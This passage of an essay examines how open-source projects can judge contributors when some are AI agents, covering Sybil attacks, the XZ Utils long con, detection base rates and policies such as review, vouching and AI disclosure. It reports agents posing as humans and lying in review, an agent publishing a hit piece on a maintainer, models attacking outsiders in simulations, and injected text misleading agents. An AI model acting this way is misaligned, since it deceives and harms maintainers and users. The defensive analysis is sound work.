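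The identifiers depend on an authority that can tell people apart. Without one, the same person can also hold several names at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows this for computer networks, where a Sybil attack means one participant posing as many. If nobody certifies identities, the only way to show that two strangers are different people is to set them a task that one of them couldn't do alone. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten people. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test and pass as any number of people.

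Douceur was writing about machines that store data and solve puzzles, but the argument applies fairly well to open-source projects. A project that admits contributors for doing useful work is also testing their resources, but it tests newcomers at different times, as they arrive, so its records can't show that five helpful accounts belong to five people. Letting accounts vouch for each other doesn't help much, because enough false accounts can vouch for any number of others.

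A good name can also change hands. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name with a history. If customers can't see when a name changes owner, firms trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good ones. If there were, customers would pay more for anything sold under a good name, so bad firms would want to buy one too. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) also finds that firms trade names in every equilibrium when clients can't observe the sale.

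In Friedman and Resnick's reading of the 1999 model, trade makes names less informative but not worthless. They also mention another Tadelis model, in which the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well until they leave. A maintainer who hopes to sell a project has the same reason to look after it. But this doesn't protect users after the sale, as the owners of websites running the 30 WordPress plugins found out.

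### When good work becomes cheap

Contribution records have been useful partly because they took a lot of effort to build. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can signal ability. If effort comes more easily to able workers, they will make more of it, and employers can use it to identify them. The signal stops working when everyone can produce it easily.

Something like this has already happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before AI writing tools were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Afterwards, employers put far less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In Galdin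 and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked at the same site and found that the correlation between tailored letters and employers' replies fell by 52% after the site introduced its own writing tool. The correlation fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which those were. Employers turned to workers' histories on the site instead, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%.

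A merged patch is more like a work history than a cover letter, because it is real work that someone has checked. A maintainer who only wants the leap-year bug fixed loses nothing if the fix took little effort, but one who also uses it to judge the contributor can be misled. Employers on Freelancer.com could turn to past work because it was harder to fake than a cover letter. In open source, agents can now produce the past work too, as Kai Gritun's two weeks of merged pull requests showed.

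Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, argue that the effort needed to write a plausible contribution used to limit how many a project received. They compared 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a forecast based on earlier years. More pull requests arrived, and the share merged from one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the forecast. The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in 2025, but the pattern fits what maintainers told them. One mentor complained that a newcomer's patch used to show what its author had misunderstood, and that "now these gaps are smeared by LLM". So a contribution record is now weaker evidence even of the contributor's own skill.

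Some of the work that builds trust took little effort even before coding agents. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan used a grammar checker to find typos and probably relied on translation software, given how many languages the translations covered. They warn that language models could make such credible activity even easier. *ARMS*, the proposal for measuring contributors' reputations, acknowledges that no such system works against someone who builds trust deliberately, but adds that "such attacks are costly for an adversary". The XZ Utils attack did take a lot of work, but such attacks are becoming easier.

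A natural response is to make newcomers wait longer before they get any authority. How well this works depends on what the waiting costs an attacker. Let c be the monthly cost of doing useful work and T the number of months before promotion. At today's value the work costs c(1−δᵀ)/(1−δ), and the gain is worth δᵀG because it comes only at the end. The probation deters an attacker who cares about money if

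δᵀG < c(1−δᵀ)/(1−δ).

Suppose δ is 0.99 and the probation lasts two years. If the work costs $2,000 a month, the attack pays only when the gain is above about $54,600. If an agent can do the work for $50 a month, that threshold drops to about $1,360. Doubling the probation to four years raises it to only about $3,100, and restoring it to $54,600 would take a probation of more than twenty years. These figures are invented, but the threshold always falls in proportion to the cost of the work.

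A longer probation also burdens honest newcomers, and many would give up. Some maintainers would give up too, because they have to review everything that arrives in the meantime. A state agency could afford $54,600 and wouldn't much care which figure applied. Cheap contributions matter more for criminals with smaller budgets, for whom a long con used to be a poor investment.

Maintainers seem to be adjusting already. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, lists weaker signals of effort among the concerns those policies must address. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). When a newcomer sent AI-written code, respondents put more weight on how the person took part in the current review than on their profile. That seems sensible, since a contributor who can explain a change probably understands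 it. But agents can take part in reviews too, and the one at myNetwork lied while doing so.

### When the account stays the same but the agent changes

Another weakness of an agent's record is that it belongs to an account. The agent loses nothing if a project bans that account, so only its operator can have a stake in staying trusted. The anonymous operator behind the matplotlib dispute had almost no such stake. Even a well-known operator with a lot to lose may end up running a quite different agent under the same account from the one that earned the record.

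| What goes wrong | How the record misleads | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The operator switches to a new model | Another model did the earlier work | No close one |
| The operator changes the instructions | The same model now has different aims | An employee whose boss gives new orders |
| Someone else takes over as operator | The new operator did not earn the trust | The sale of the WordPress plugins |
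| A thief steals the credentials | The thief acts under a trusted name | The theft of the axios maintainer's account |
| The agent reads misleading material | A reliable agent acts on false information | The fake company that deceived the axios maintainer |
| Many accounts run a model with the same flaw | They can all fail at once | Only a weak one, such as colleagues with the same training |

Switching to a new model is the change with the least precedent. People change too, but an account that switches models can start behaving like a different contributor overnight. The new model can be better or worse than the old one. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders far more often than the older GPT-5.5, but Mythos 5.1 did so far less often than Mythos 5. A maintainer couldn't detect either kind of change from the account's history.

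Instructions can matter nearly as much. An explicit ban on attacking the maintainers usually stopped Mythos 5, even halfway through its attack. An operator can add or remove such a ban at any time without the pull request reviewers seeing it. A company can give an employee new orders just as privately, but the employee might refuse or warn someone. Some models also refuse harmful instructions, but a maintainer can't count on a refusal without knowing which model is running.

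*ARMS* proposes to track the model family, the exact version, the software around the model, and the operator separately. Otherwise a careful operator might be blamed for somebody else's faulty tool, or several versions of a fast-changing agent might share one score. This is the right way to divide the record, but it requires an identity system that reliably shows which version wrote each change. *ARMS* treats such a system as a precondition that doesn't exist yet. With separate records, an agent would also start nearly from scratch with every new model, which at the current pace could be every few months.

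Misleading input differs from the other cases because neither the agent nor the operator has changed. An agent may have fixed 200 bugs in clean repositories and then read a tainted one. Its record shows only how it behaves on the kind of material it has already read. Human contributors can be misled too, as Saayman was after years of good work on axios.

When many accounts run the same model, a single flaw in it makes all their records weaker evidence. Suppose 200 accounts with different, honest operators run a model that mishandles one kind of planted text. Every account has the same weakness, and the records won't show it until the text appears. Shared flaws also weaken review. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of harmful changes will get past both. If both are agents running the same model and they overlook the same things, close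 to 20% could get past both. Douceur worried about attackers who defeat this kind of double-checking by pretending to be several people, but agents that share a model can defeat it even when each has a different, honest operator.

### Looking for attackers in contribution data

A good record can't rule out an attacker, and practitioners doubt that its details can expose one. At an industry meeting in September 2024, they generally considered malicious commits hard to detect, according to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025). One participant compared the task to the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Participants also pointed out that a lack of reputation doesn't show bad intent, because every developer starts without one.

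*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) is the most concrete attempt so far. Nealon collected public data on 1,996 people who had opened a pull request in XZ Utils or in one of 19 comparison projects connected to systemd, the service manager through which the XZ backdoor reached OpenSSH. Nealon loaded the data into a graph database, which stores people, projects and changes as a network, and searched it for two patterns from Jia Tan's history.

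One search looked for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without anyone else's review. It found 40 people who had ever done so, and further limits on how long they had been around cut the list to four. The other search looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while present for less than 20% of its history. A similar limit on how recently they had started cut that list to four as well. Jia Tan was on both lists, having written 17.4% of XZ's commits while present for 12.5% of its history.

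The other three people on each list were legitimate. One had contributed for years under an email address that wasn't linked to their current account. Others had email addresses from the same company as a maintainer. One contributor to PCRE2, a text-searching library, appeared on both lists and looked more suspicious than Jia Tan, the actual attacker. This contributor first merged an unreviewed pull request of their own after two months and went on to merge 43, compared with ten months and 24 for Jia Tan. But they had met the previous maintainer in person and taken over the project with his blessing.

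The searches raised three false alarms among about 2,000 people, a rate of 0.15%. They would probably do worse on new projects, because Nealon chose the limits after looking at the results and already knew who the attacker was. The detection rate is unknown, because the data contained only one attacker and Nealon built the searches around him. The searches found no new attackers. Nealon concludes that both patterns are viable warning signs, which is fair if a warning sign means a reason to look again.

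The search for self-merged changes could have raised an alert in time, because Jia Tan first met its condition in December 2022, fourteen months before the backdoored release. But anyone who followed up would have found a hard-working co-maintainer whom Collin had chosen himself, much as Nealon found at PCRE2.

Welsh and colleagues use more kinds of data but study only one project. They examined XZ's commits, issues and mailing list from 2008 to 2025, measuring the size of changes, the hour of each commit, Jia Tan's centrality, and the tone and style of messages. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines in each file touched, while Collin changed 47. Jia Tan's average is unreliable because the changes varied enormously in size, and a few very large ones could account for much of the gap. Jia Tan had committed harmless code at odd hours before, so Welsh and colleagues accept that the timing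 alone might not have stood out.

They also sorted Jia Tan's messages by features such as sentence length and punctuation. The messages separated most clearly into two groups, which the researchers take as a hint that two people used the account. This is weak evidence, because the method will divide anyone's writing into as many groups as requested, and one person may well write differently when announcing a release than when answering a complaint.

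This position paper proposes a research direction and reports no error rates. The "topology" in its title is a network model of a project's files, authors and the relationships between them. Software would update the model over time and pick out files where an author's influence and dealings with other people had both changed sharply. Those files would get intensive security testing.

*ARMS* takes the opposite approach by scoring a contributor's security record and treating a low score as a reason for more care. Its worked example gives Jia Tan a low score because the account was new and had little public history and few connections. That describes the account in October 2021, when Jia Tan was harmless and had no authority. It also describes many honest people. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular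 GitHub projects. However, *ARMS* recommends extra checks for people with thin records and advises against rejecting them.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a far better detector would have trouble identifying attackers, because they are so rare. Suppose one contributor in 100,000 is running a long con, and a detector catches 95% of these attackers while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest contributors. No published system has been shown to perform this well.

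Among 100,000 contributors, the detector would on average flag 0.95 attackers and 1% of the other 99,999, which is about 1,000 honest people. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,000. If someone spent two hours on each alert, they would need about a year of full-time work to get through them all, and 1,000 honest volunteers would have come under suspicion.

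The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. With Nealon's false-alarm rate of 0.15%, about one alert in 160 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 honest contributors.

Combining two tests helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent tests with the assumed error rates would together flag about ten honest people in 100,000 and still catch 90% of attackers, so about one alert in 12 would be real. But tests based on the same history tend to make the same mistakes. If Nealon's two searches had been independent, the chance that an honest person would appear on both lists would have been less than one in 200. The PCRE2 maintainer appeared on both because taking over a project quickly produces both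 patterns.

The figure of one in 100,000 is a guess. At most two long cons are publicly known, among about 1.9 million listed maintainers, so the true rate could be much lower. It could also be higher, since some attackers may still be undiscovered and cheap agents could encourage more people to try. The same detector would be more useful if long cons were more common. With 100 attackers among 100,000 contributors, about one in 12 of its alerts would be correct, provided its error rates stayed the same. Those rates might change, because honest agents also have new accounts, work at all hours and produce a lot in a short time.

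How a project responds to an alert matters as much as how often the alert is right. Nealon asks investigators not to presume malice, and Welsh and colleagues would use an alert to decide which files to test. Rereading a contributor's last few changes might take an evening and doesn't require accusing anyone. If a project instead suspended everyone its software flagged, it would lose far more helpers than attackers, and many projects have only one or two helpers.

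## Which rules about contributors still work when some are agents?

A maintainer who can't tell what a contributor intends can still limit how much depends on the answer. Most projects have rules for this, and they wrote most of them with people in mind. Seven common practices fare differently once some contributors are agents:

| Practice | What it assumes | Would it have helped? | With agents |
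|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a second person | Two people judge a change separately | Perhaps at axios, if it had covered releases; doubtful at XZ Utils | Works with changes: one vote per operator, at least one human |
| Permissions in steps | Good conduct with little power predicts good conduct with more | Probably at event-stream; Jia Tan passed every step | Works with changes: a new model or operator starts again |
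| Identity checks and vouching | A known person has something to lose | Perhaps at event-stream; unclear at XZ Utils; not at axios | Works with changes: check the operator |
| Disclosure of AI use | Contributors tell the truth | With Kai Gritun, if the operator had obeyed; not at myNetwork | Fails as protection, but helps reviewers of honest work |
| A named human for each change | Someone can explain the change and can be found later | Partly at matplotlib; not at XZ Utils | Works unchanged |
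| Removal of unused access | People who have stopped working don't need permissions | Not in the main cases | Works with changes: access ends with the task |
| Planned succession, paid or shared maintenance | A trustworthy successor exists | Probably at event-stream and XZ Utils | Fails if the successor is an agent |

### Review by a second person

Many projects require someone other than the author to approve each change. The US research centre S3C2 holds closed meetings on supply-chain security. At one in November 2023, before the XZ disclosure, participants listed multiple reviewers as a defence against malicious commits, provided the process didn't annoy contributors (*S3C2 Summit 2023-11*, 2024). *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten practitioners in September 2025 saw a risk in relying on a single maintainer or reviewer, but also found safeguards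 such as multiple reviewers hard to scale.

A review rule protects users only if it covers what they install. The axios attackers published straight to npm, so reviewing pull requests could not have stopped them. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, also has a rule for releases. At least three members of a project's management committee must vote for a release, and each must first check the signed source package and build it on their own hardware. If axios had had such a rule and the registry had enforced it, the attackers could not have published a release with one stolen account. XZ Utils would have needed a third maintainer to follow this rule, and a voter would have had to compare the archive with the repository to find the backdoor, because the backdoored version built without errors.

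Two approvals are also worth less than they seem if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Let p be the chance that one reviewer misses a harmful change, and let ρ (rho) measure how far two reviewers' mistakes coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss the change is then

p² + ρp(1−p).

| One reviewer misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
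|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 43.4% | 19% | 31% | 43% |
| 80.6% | 65% | 73% | 81% |

The lower two rows use the miss rates that Wu and Lu found for one class of memory bug in the Linux kernel, at baseline and in the hardest type of patch. Those rates are for the kernel's whole review process rather than one person, so I wouldn't read the rows as forecasts. Still, when flaws are hardest to see, a second reviewer catches few of the ones the first missed, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

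All of this assumes that reviewers are honest. If one operator controls both the author's account and the approving account, a deliberate attack passes the second review every time. GitHub lets a project count approvals only from people who already have write access. Under that setting, the approval of the invented engineer at myNetwork would not have counted, though she could still have influenced the maintainer. The setting stops helping once an operator has two agents with write access. Two colleagues at one company pose a milder risk because their employer could instruct both, but either might refuse or tell someone.

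A project that lets agents review should count approvals by operator rather than by account, give no vote to an agent whose operator it doesn't know, and require at least one human approval from outside the author's organisation. Applying these rules is harder than writing them, because they depend on accurate information about who operates each account.

Agents with different, honest operators may still run the same model. A kernel patch series shows what other people can add. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, posted ten patches for an old performance problem. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Despite that testing and review, and Torvalds's long experience with the kernel,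 other reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order.

The kernel project also has a review bot called Sashiko. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that developers run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented faults. Using several models is better than running one model twice. If maintainers look only at faults that several models flag, they will waste less time on imaginary bugs, but they will overlook real ones that only one model found. The models are also not fully independent, since some injected text works on several model families.

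LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has a stricter policy that forbids automated tools from publishing review comments no human has checked, although reviewers may use such tools privately. Either arrangement can work as long as the tool's review supplements human approval. If a project lets an agent's approval replace a human's because the agent is usually right, it loses that safeguard. Practitioners at the September 2025 meeting were already worried that reliance on model output may weaken review.

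### Permissions in steps

Debian has a stage between newcomer and full member, called Debian Maintainer. A Maintainer may upload only the packages that a Debian Developer has entrusted to them, while a Developer may upload any package. At Apache, a project's management committee votes on whether to make a contributor a committer, who has permission to change the code. The committee may later invite that committer to join it and vote on releases.

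Granting access in steps works well against careless contributors, who tend to reveal themselves early, while they can do little damage. It works much less well against a patient attacker. Jia Tan got access to the bug reports, then the code, then the releases, and behaved well at each stage. Dominic Tarr gave right9ctrl the right to publish event-stream without any earlier stages. If right9ctrl had only been able to propose changes, Tarr would have had to review the new component before it was published. He knew the package well enough to do that, but he wanted to stop working on it.

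When a contributor is an agent, the project has to decide exactly what is earning each permission. A permission should belong to a particular combination of operator and model, and lapse when either changes, because the record that justified it belongs to the old combination. Rahman and colleagues report that participants in September 2025 suggested treating agents as identities in their own right, though they were discussing systems that build software and train models, not who may merge code.

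LLVM may have the best working example of a narrow permission for an agent. It bans agents that act without human approval, except for one bot that helps maintain the files for a build tool called Bazel. The project council approved the bot for that job only, and considers any further exception separately. This kind of permission suits an agent better than a promotion does. LLVM says that granting commit access liberally has been a big part of its growth. A volunteer who never gets any responsibility will probably leave, but an agent won't be discouraged, so a project loses very little by never letting it merge its own changes.

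### Identity checks and vouching

Participants at the July 2025 government meeting disagreed about how much a maintainer's identity matters. Hamer and colleagues say one camp favoured zero trust, vetting everything and if necessary banning software in which the authorities found inappropriate foreign influence. The other camp thought compulsory identification was the opposite of what open source stands for. They preferred to look at a project's visible record, including how well people maintain it and which countries its maintainers are associated with. But those associations are also information about identity, and for a pseudonymous maintainer they would be a guess.

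The case for checking identities is that a person with a known name can't easily come back under another, and may face legal consequences. A Debian-style meeting would have forced whoever ran the Jia Tan account to send a real person. That might have deterred a criminal, but a state agency could presumably have found someone to send. Identity checks would not have helped axios, because its maintainer was who he seemed to be.

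But identity checks would exclude some honest contributors. Some volunteers use a pseudonym because they have been stalked or harassed, or live under a government that would punish them for their work. Others just think their identity is nobody's business. A lone maintainer also has no good way to verify passports and shouldn't store copies of them. I think whether a project asks for a legal name should depend on what the contributor is allowed to do. Demanding one from everyone who fixes a typo would drive away many honest people and prevent very little harm. It is much more reasonable to ask the few people who can publish releases of a package with 100 million weekly downloads, and even then the project could let a trusted organisation hold their names and keep them private.

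Vouching requires less, because it relies on what existing members know about someone rather than on documents. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch that makes the practice explicit. A project keeps a public text file of people its members have vouched for, and can automatically reject pull requests from everyone else. Members can also denounce an account, which blocks it. Each project decides what a person must do to be vouched for, and projects can use one another's lists.

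Requiring a member to vouch for new contributors is a sensible answer to floods of unwanted pull requests. Kai Gritun could not have opened 103 of them in two weeks if each project had required this first, and the agent at myNetwork would have needed someone's approval before its code appeared. The rule is much weaker against a patient attacker. Collin would certainly have vouched for Jia Tan in 2022, and in effect he did when the people running Google's testing service asked him. A shared list of vouched contributors could automatically repeat that mistake in every project that relied on it. A project can reduce the risk by treating a vouch from outside the project only as permission to open a pull request.

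Identity checks and vouching have to apply to an agent's operator, because the agent itself has no passport or acquaintances. A vouch should cover a specific agent run by a specific person, and end if the account changes hands. Agents shouldn't be able to vouch for one another, because one operator may run them all.

### Disclosure of AI use

The Linux kernel has tried mandatory disclosure of AI use and largely given up on it. From Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, contributors had to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag giving the tool and the exact model, in a format set out in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. By July some developers wanted to drop the rule. In a proposal that Pinchart (2026) quotes in full in *Documentation*, Jeff Layton objected that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained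 what the information was for.

Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, recalled that the reason for naming the model in a patch's tag was to let developers find the affected commits if a court ruled against the model on copyright, or if it turned out to favour certain kinds of security flaw. He didn't know whether the name would ever prove useful for either purpose. Others proposed writing just "LLM", or recording what the model had done, such as design or testing. Later that month Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

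Greg Kroah-Hartman argued for keeping the tag because he wanted to know when a patch came from a language model so that he could review it accordingly. Of contributors who lied about it, he wrote in the *Documentation* discussion, "that's on them". Another developer in that discussion argued that disclosure helps even if only some people declare their AI use, because those patches become easier to handle and reviewers don't have to ask a question that can upset people. The reply in the *coding-assistants* discussion was that nobody can enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny using AI and there is no definite proof.

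About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the run-up to Linux 7.3 had the AI disclosure tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it. The maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a summit in Prague on 8 October, and Kroah-Hartman now supported its removal.

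The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still ask contributors to disclose which tools they used, for which parts, and with what prompts. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report from the summit that this information should go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers, instead of the permanent changelog. *Corporate Linux* is scornful of this, pointing out that if serious defects appear later, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused them. This is a real loss, because if one model turns out to have a particular weakness, a permanent record would be the quickest way to find its work. But a record that covers only a tenth of the commits would have missed most of that model's work.

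So disclosure helps reviewers deal with honest contributors but doesn't stop anyone from lying. Its one use against liars is that a project can remove them for the lie without first proving that their code was malicious. The maintainers who dealt with Kai Gritun would have had that option. The rule works best if contributors lose little by telling the truth. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers review declared AI work at a lower priority or reject it outright, so a contributor who expects that has a good reason not to declare it.

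A project can require more information about an agent that has its own account, because it can grant that account permissions in return. It can require the operator's name and the model version before granting any permission beyond opening a pull request, and withdraw the permission if either proves false.

### A human who answers for the change

The kernel's remaining rules are mostly about responsibility. Every kernel patch has a "Signed-off-by" line, in which someone certifies that they have the right to submit it. The current kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding that line. The human who adds it must have reviewed all the AI-generated code and takes full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but "must never send anything itself". This focus on responsibility goes back to the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, where developers treated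 human accountability as non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

Several other projects have much the same rule. At LLVM, the contributor is always the author, must read everything an AI model wrote before asking anyone else to read it, and should be able to answer questions about it. NumPy's *AI Policy* also forbids contributors from having AI generate their explanations. matplotlib requires any new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand it, according to Scott Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

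The rule that a responsible human must be able to explain a change applies unchanged to agents, because it never depended on who typed the code. But these policies mostly test whether someone can explain the change, not whether that person could be found afterwards. Jia Tan could explain every change and answered questions about XZ for two years, and nobody knows who Jia Tan was. Lin and colleagues report that at the March 2025 industry meeting, one participant proposed a penalty to deter malicious commits, which would require identifying the person responsible.

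For ordinary pull requests, an explanation is probably enough, since a maintainer will read the code anyway. Once maintainers stop reading everything, the project should ask for a person who can be found. The signature also doesn't guarantee that the signer paid attention, as the Perl maintainer's 575 merged pull requests in three weeks suggest.

### Should a project ban agents?

The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills to researchers, doesn't allow contributions by agents in any of its repositories. Its policy describes agents as a significant security risk that takes humans out of the process after the first prompt. The project behind QEMU, a program that emulates one kind of computer on another, went further in 2025 and decided to decline any contribution it believed to contain AI-generated content, mainly because of doubts about copyright. Kant (2025), in *Strengthen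 our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, called QEMU's policy much stricter than the one LLVM was drafting, but noted that it allows exceptions.

The strongest reason for a ban is that it saves maintainers' time. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project had managed without a formal rule against nuisance contributions until AI-assisted ones increased during 2025. LLVM now calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth. It also bars the use of AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue". A ban lets a volunteer close a pull request in seconds without arguing about its merits, which is what Shambaugh expected to happen at matplotlib.

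The opponents argue that a project would lose useful contributions. Torvalds has said that AI fixes drove most of the progress in a recent version of the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, and one part of the kernel saw more AI-written fixes than bug reports. He thinks judging developers by their tools is absurd, and has sarcastically suggested that the kernel might as well forbid compilers. When the NuttX operating system project voted in February 2026 on copying matplotlib's policy word for word, a participant named Jehudi proposed penalising only low-value contributions from bots, because automated submission is a natural next step and some of it will be good.

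Much of this disagreement comes from treating AI-written code and unattended agents as the same thing. Torvalds was defending developers who understand what their tools produce, and the kernel project still doesn't allow an assistant to submit anything. Reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written code, so a ban on it is very hard to enforce. Banning unsupervised agents is easier to defend, especially in a small project, and a project can make exceptions, as LLVM did.

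Neither kind of ban would have stopped the agent at myNetwork, which posed as a person. A ban also most affects operators who disclose their agents. If only honest operators stay away, the remaining agents will be less trustworthy on average. So if a project has enough people to manage declared agents, I would rather it let them contribute in limited ways than ban them. Many projects don't, and a ban is a good choice for them.

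### Access that nobody uses

People who stop working on a project often keep permission to change it for years. Projects that remove unused access assume that people who are away don't need it and can ask for it back. None of the main cases began with a forgotten account, so there is little evidence of how much removing access would have prevented. But removing it takes little effort, and a thief could use any dormant account that can still publish.

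In Apache's tradition, by contrast, merit doesn't expire, so a committer who disappears for five years is still a committer. People value that, and nobody wants to tell a volunteer who has been ill that they no longer belong. A project can let absent committers keep the title but suspend their commit permission, which carries the risk, until they come back.

Removing access that is no longer needed matters more with agents, and it should happen sooner. An operator can start an agent for an afternoon's work and forget about its account and keys. In the AI Security Institute's incident, later agents picked up GitHub accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Access should therefore end with the task. Inactivity is a poor test of whether access is still needed, because an agent can go on sending small updates long after its operator has lost interest. It is better to ask the operator every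 few months whether they still want the access, and to remove it if no human replies.

### Planned succession

A maintainer who plans a handover in advance doesn't have to decide on one while exhausted. The plan might name a successor or a foundation to hold the publishing rights, or state that the project will close if nobody suitable comes forward. Tarr had no such plan and gave event-stream to the first person who asked. Announcing that the project was closing would have annoyed some users, but it would have reduced the risk of their bitcoin being stolen.

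Participants at the S3C2 meetings saw money as part of the answer. Lin and colleagues report that participants at the March 2025 meeting discussed an economic web to support the upstream maintainers companies depend on, specifically to prevent another XZ. The government participants talked about helping small projects that may not want to adopt security practices themselves. As an example, they cited the funding initiative Alpha-Omega's work with Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing. Hamer and colleagues report that people in that effort audited Airflow's dependencies and then found or created alternatives.

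A salary would have given Collin time to review contributions to XZ Utils and a reason not to feel that he owed strangers an apology. But it would not have made him suspicious of Jia Tan, and the funder might well have hired Jia Tan as the obvious candidate. Payment helps most if the funder also brings in a second person it already knows, so that the maintainer doesn't have to choose a partner from whoever turns up. I expect this to do more good than most of the other rules here, because the maintainers in these cases were approached when they were short of help.

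An agent can't succeed a maintainer, because handing the project to an agent means handing it to the agent's operator. If the operator is suitable, the maintainer should appoint them by name. Agents may still relieve some of the pressure on maintainers. A maintainer who can clear a backlog with their own agent has less need of a stranger's help, although somebody still has to read the agent's output.

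Projects should also announce publicly when a new maintainer takes over, so that companies and distributions that approved the project under the old one know to review it again. Users of the 30 WordPress plugins never had the chance to do this.

### When strangers are in a hurry

In most of the cases that involved persuasion, unknown accounts pressed for something: a new maintainer at XZ, a merge at F-Droid, an update at Debian, and authority at OpenJS. Most people who complain about a slow project are just annoyed, and a maintainer can't tell them apart from people attempting a deception. The maintainer doesn't need to, as long as they decide in advance that pressure will never make anything happen sooner.

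The small date library could use a short rule. If accounts with no history in the project demand that it merge a change, make a release or appoint someone, the maintainer waits two weeks before acting and gives nobody new permissions during that time. Further supporters don't shorten the wait, because one operator with agents can now produce a dozen articulate supporters in an afternoon. During the wait, the maintainer shows the request to somebody outside the discussion, such as a maintainer of a neighbouring project. The OpenJS council recognised that the emails it received were suspicious partly because several people could compare them.

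Real emergencies occur, so the rule needs an exception that doesn't depend on who is asking. Someone who reports a vulnerability should be able to say what it is, privately if necessary, which the senders of the OpenJS emails didn't do. If an existing maintainer can confirm the fault, the project should fix it quickly, preferably with a patch written by a maintainer. The urgency applies only to fixing the bug, and the person who found it still has to wait as long as anyone else for commit access.

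Such a delay would have had a modest effect on XZ. Collin had long been thinking about a co-maintainer, and another two weeks in June 2022 would hardly have changed his mind, though he might have found it easier to write "our rule is two weeks" than to explain his health to strangers. The delay would have mattered more at Debian, which adopted version 5.6.1 two days after the unknown accounts began asking for it and two days before Freund published his findings. Even a one-week wait would have kept that version out, although the first backdoored version had already been in Debian's unstable edition for a month.

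The same response suits other weak signals. Practitioners in September 2025 mentioned odd commit times and sudden changes to a contributor's cryptographic keys, which Rahman and colleagues describe as light hints about where to look more closely. In November 2023, participants had said they would rather put up with false alarms than miss a real threat. A company with a security team can easily take that position, but it works for a volunteer only if a false alarm means an evening's reading or a short delay. At F-Droid, two of the people urging the merge had real histories in open source, so accusing them of running a conspiracy would have wronged them in a way that asking them to wait would not.

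Maintainers who use an agent to sort incoming requests should make sure it cannot waive the delay. A message designed to sound urgent may work on the agent as well as on a person, and the agent may not mention it.

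## Which technical checks hold whoever wrote the code?

Rules about operators and vouching work only if somebody finds out who is behind an account, but some technical checks give the same result whether the author is a volunteer, a spy or an agent. For example, a server can reject a change that skipped a required step, and anyone can compare a release with the public source. Each check tests only for a narrow problem, however, and a harmful change from a trusted maintainer can legitimately pass several of them.

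### Protecting the main branch

Most projects build their releases from a main branch, the agreed current version of the code. On GitHub and similar sites, a project can protect this branch so that the site accepts only changes that come through a pull request, pass the tests and get the required approvals. This ensures that each change follows those steps, but not that the approver understood it, and it doesn't cover anything outside the branch. At XZ Utils, branch protection could have made Jia Tan wait for Collin to approve the test files, which nobody can read like source code. It would not have applied to the altered build script, which was only in the release archives.

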